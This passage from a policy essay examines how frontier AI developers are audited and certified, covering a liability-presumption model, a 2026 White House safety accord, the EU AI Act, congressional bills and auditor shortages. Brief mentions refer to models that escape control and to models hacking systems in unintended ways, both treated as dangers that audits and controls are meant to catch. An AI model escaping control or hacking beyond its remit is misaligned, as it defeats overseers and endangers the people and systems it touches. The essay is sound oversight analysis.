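
The argument for offering protection from lawsuits is that voluntary schemes need a reward, as Malta's lack of applicants suggests. This protection is valuable to nearly every developer, even one with few customers, and it costs the state little. As safeguards, the original bill would have required each certifier to have a plan for dealing with specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and models that escape control, and the attorney general to set rules on conflicts of interest.

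The case against it is that fear of lawsuits already gives developers a reason to be careful, and the reward weakens that reason for anyone who gets a certificate undeservedly. Which effect is larger depends on the certifier. Suppose a careful developer can expect to pay *G* in damages and a careless one *B*, and a certificate reduces payments by a fraction *h*. As before, *s* is the pass rate for careful developers and *f* for careless ones. If both apply, the amount a developer saves in damages by being careful is

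$$(B-G) + h\,(G\,s - B\,f)$$

The first part is the saving without any scheme. The second is the effect of the presumption, which helps only if

$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{B}{G}$$

For example, let *G* be $20 million, *B* $80 million and *h* one half. Without a scheme, being careful saves the developer $60 million in damages. With a strict certifier that passes 90% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones, it saves $65 million. With a lax certifier that passes 90% of careful developers and 70% of careless ones, it saves $41 million. If the tests cost $50 million, the developer runs them with no scheme or a strict certifier, but skips them with a lax one.

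The condition is harder to meet when carelessness is more dangerous. If a careless developer could expect to pay ten times as much as a careful one, even the strict certifier would slightly weaken the incentive to be careful, because it is only nine times as likely to pass the careful developer as the careless one. So a presumption is least suitable for the worst risks, unless the certifier is extraordinarily accurate. Under either certifier, people injured by a model get less money, including some who have a good claim.

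The formula leaves out some developers who may not expect to pay damages, because they would go bankrupt first or because victims could never trace the harm to them. The threat of lawsuits does little to make these developers careful, so the presumption would do little to reduce their care, which counts in its favour. But the protection it offers won't attract them either.

A narrower presumption might avoid most of the damage. A legislature could limit it to the matters and the model version that the certifier examined, and withdraw it from any developer that misled its certifier. The original bill tied protection to certification at the time of the injury, which encourages developers to keep their certificates current. But a current certificate could still rest on tests of an earlier model.

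### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit themselves to four layers:

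1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing independently.
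4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is a sensible structure, and banks have used something like it for decades, but it lets the company set the standard it is audited against. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". If the company intends its filter to stop half of all requests for help with a cyberattack, and it does, the auditor should report that the control works.

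The accord doesn't define "independent" or "frontier". It doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government, so the findings may reach only the board. A company that ignores a bad report breaks its commitment but doesn't break the law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, without saying who might sit on it.

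The accord had no deadlines until December. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to some, reports Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
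| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check on compliance |

The auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. This timing could be useful if they warn a company that its draft standards are too vague to check. It could also compromise them, because an auditor who helps write a standard will be reluctant to criticise it later. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

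Anthropic had started before the deadlines existed. Besides giving METR employee-like access, it is working with SecureBio, which it names as an evaluator, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but the other five signatories are free to choose looser conditions, which is the gap Desai complained about. Accenture is too large to depend on one developer's fees, but part of its business is helping companies and governments adopt AI. That gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, which could still affect its independence.

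The accord could be more useful as a rehearsal for the statutory audit that signatories meeting Illinois's thresholds will need from 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then. A company that discovers in 2027 that its test records are disorganized can fix them before it has to publish anything.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models they are built on. For most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the company that makes the system assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Some biometric systems must be assessed by a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a national government has designated. If AI is part of a product that already needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, that assessment also covers the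 Act's requirements.

A European hospital that buys diagnostic software can therefore expect an outside body to have examined it. If its doctors instead use a general-purpose chatbot that the developer doesn't market for medical use, no such body will have examined it. Some of the high-risk duties won't apply until 2027 or 2028.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a certificate before releasing it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test each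 model, unless it is similar to one that has already proved safe enough or they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

The second exception is realistic because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers a reason not to search hard for them. The evaluators' findings go into a report for the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. Illinois requires more public disclosure.

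The EU's penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or 200 times the top Illinois penalty for a single violation. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines a year later. In the incentive condition, a loss of that size could easily justify $40 million of testing if there was a reasonable chance that the Commission would discover a violation and act on it.

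Other laws already require outside assessment. Cooley points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and to Vietnam's AI law, which requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. The repeat testing makes an assessment less likely to go out of date unnoticed.

### Proposals in Congress

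The US federal government has no audit law for frontier AI developers. The July 2026 text of the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act), a House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that a revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

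Transformer compares it with two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to a licence. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. This liability rule is nearly the opposite of the presumption in the first version of SB 813. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit would remain in place under any of them.

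### Audit reports in court

Developers have reason to fear honest audits. Cooley warns that a report can become a "roadmap" for regulators by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practices, and that the findings may become evidence in lawsuits. The Illinois Act gives injured people no right to sue over a violation of the Act. But someone suing for ordinary negligence could show the jury a published report in which the auditor warned about the fault that caused the injury.

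Attaching consequences to an audit could make the audit worse. A developer might steer its auditor away from a suspected problem, press for vague wording, or have its lawyers commission the work in the hope of keeping it confidential. The law firm Cooley advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in the process. In a voluntary scheme, the developer can also avoid creating evidence of a problem by skipping the audit.

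A compulsory audit removes the last option, and the Illinois Act limits the others somewhat by requiring auditors to list their methods and every material deviation. The Act also exempts auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them. A report that identifies a fault mostly hurts a developer that then fails to fix it, because one that fixed the fault within a week can show the jury the same report as proof of care. A legislature that was still worried could give developers a short period after each finding, say 60 days, to fix the fault before the report counts against them.

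The opposite worry is that audits will protect developers too well. Even without a legal presumption, a company will show the jury a clean report. The report's weight should depend on what the auditor did. The Illinois format helps the injured person here because the report has to make clear, for example, that the auditor read documents for three weeks and never ran the model. The accord has no such rule, so a company could cite an auditor's approval and withhold the details.

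### Small developers and scarce auditors

PYMNTS reports that opponents of the audit requirement during the Illinois debate included TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. A common complaint about such rules is that only large companies can afford them. A $1 million audit would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $5 million, but only 0.2% of the revenue of a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million.

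The threshold largely resolves the complaint, since a developer with revenue below $500 million needs no audit. The state may also charge large developers proportionate fees to cover the cost of running the Act, and small developers don't pay them. But the exemption leaves the gap described above, because revenue measures how much a company can afford and not how dangerous its models are. A legislature could close the gap by requiring audits of every developer above a computing threshold and funding the smaller developers' audits through a levy on the larger ones.

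A shortage of auditors is harder to fix by law. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has only a few hundred specialists, but that may be enough to meet the December deadline. METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to study a single question. If each of the six signatories needed ten such studies a year, the work would take about 1,650 person-weeks, or 36 people working for a year. The shortage would become a problem if laws required continuous monitoring, if many more companies needed audits, or if most of the specialists had worked for the developers they were supposed to assess.

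Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. It acknowledged that there are still no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of funding them. If a developer pays to train evaluators, they may come to think as it does.

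If demand for audits grows faster than expertise, new audit firms can win business most easily by being quick and cheap. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor who would be subject to the rules it calls for, argues that a credible audit market also protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Illinois lets developers hire either kind of auditor, provided the cheap one can show that it has worked with a few experts.
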